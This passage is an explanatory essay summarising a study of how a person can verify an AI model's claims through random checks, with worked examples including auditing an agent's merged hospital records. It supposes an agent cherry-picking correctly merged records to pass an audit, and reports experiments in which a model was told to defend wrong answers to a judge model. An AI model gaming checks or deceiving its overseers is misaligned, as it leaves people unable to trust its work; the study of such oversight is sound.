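Most people who rely on an AI system have no second debater. They ask one model for an answer, question it and then decide, as judges do in consultancy. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when this can give a person good grounds for accepting a claim she could not have established herself. She doesn't need to see inside the model, but several conditions have to hold:

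- The claim is definitely true or false, and it stays the same throughout the questioning.
- Each check has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model says.
- The person carries out each check correctly with a known minimum probability.
- She has time for enough checks.

Let *d* be the chance that a correctly performed check exposes a false claim, and *c* the chance that she performs the check correctly. A false claim then passes one check with probability at most 1 − *c* × *d*, and passes *n* checks with probability at most (1 − *c* × *d*)ⁿ. She rejects the claim as soon as it fails a check, and accepts it once this bound falls below her chosen error rate. The guarantee holds even if the model adapts its answers to her earlier questions.

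Zhang and colleagues use the example of a conference schedule that must meet 100 requirements, such as not putting a speaker in two rooms at once. The organiser picks a requirement at random and compares the entries with the original records. If only one requirement fails, *d* is 1/100. With *c* at 90%, she needs 332 passed checks to bring the risk of accepting a bad schedule below 5%. She would do better to go through the whole list twice, which takes 200 checks and would catch the failure 99% of the time if her slips are independent. More checks also give her more chances to reject a good schedule by mistake.

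Random checks work much better when one error affects many possible tests. To check the product of two large tables of numbers, a person can multiply both the original tables and the claimed product by the same random column of zeros and ones, and compare the results. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time. Using assumed figures for human reliability, which nobody has measured in people, Zhang and colleagues calculate that five such tests would miss a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time. Doing the whole multiplication once would miss one up to 6.2% of the time, because the person might slip. If they assume the full multiplication is easier, it also meets their targets.

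The official can use this method for parts of the hospital study. Suppose the agent says that it merged every patient record correctly, and she wants to rule out errors in more than 5% of them. She draws 59 records at random and compares each with the hospital's original. If more than 5% of all the records were wrong, there would be a less than 5% chance that all 59 matched, provided she made no mistakes in comparing them. She has to draw the records herself, because the agent could choose 59 that it had merged correctly.

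She has no such list for the decision to drop the eleventh hospital. If she asks the agent why it did so, its explanation may be clear and sensible, but under these rules it doesn't count as evidence until she can check something in it. It may still help her decide where to look. Zhang and colleagues let a reviewer follow up suspicious answers as long as a fixed share of the checks stays random. But with no opponent to point out the weak spot, she has to think of the right question herself.

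Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which one model questioned another, but without the prescribed checks or the acceptance rule. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers and 15% of its wrong ones. On a much harder exam, it accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones (32% versus 25%). A stronger pair did better on the same exam, with Gemini 3.1 Pro accepting 73% of GPT-5.5's correct answers and 37% of its wrong ones.

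When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to the science questions, Haiku accepted it in only 6% to 9% of runs, less often than it accepted Sonnet's honest mistakes. One likely reason is that Sonnet had to lie on every question, including easy ones, while its honest mistakes were mostly on questions that were hard for Haiku too.
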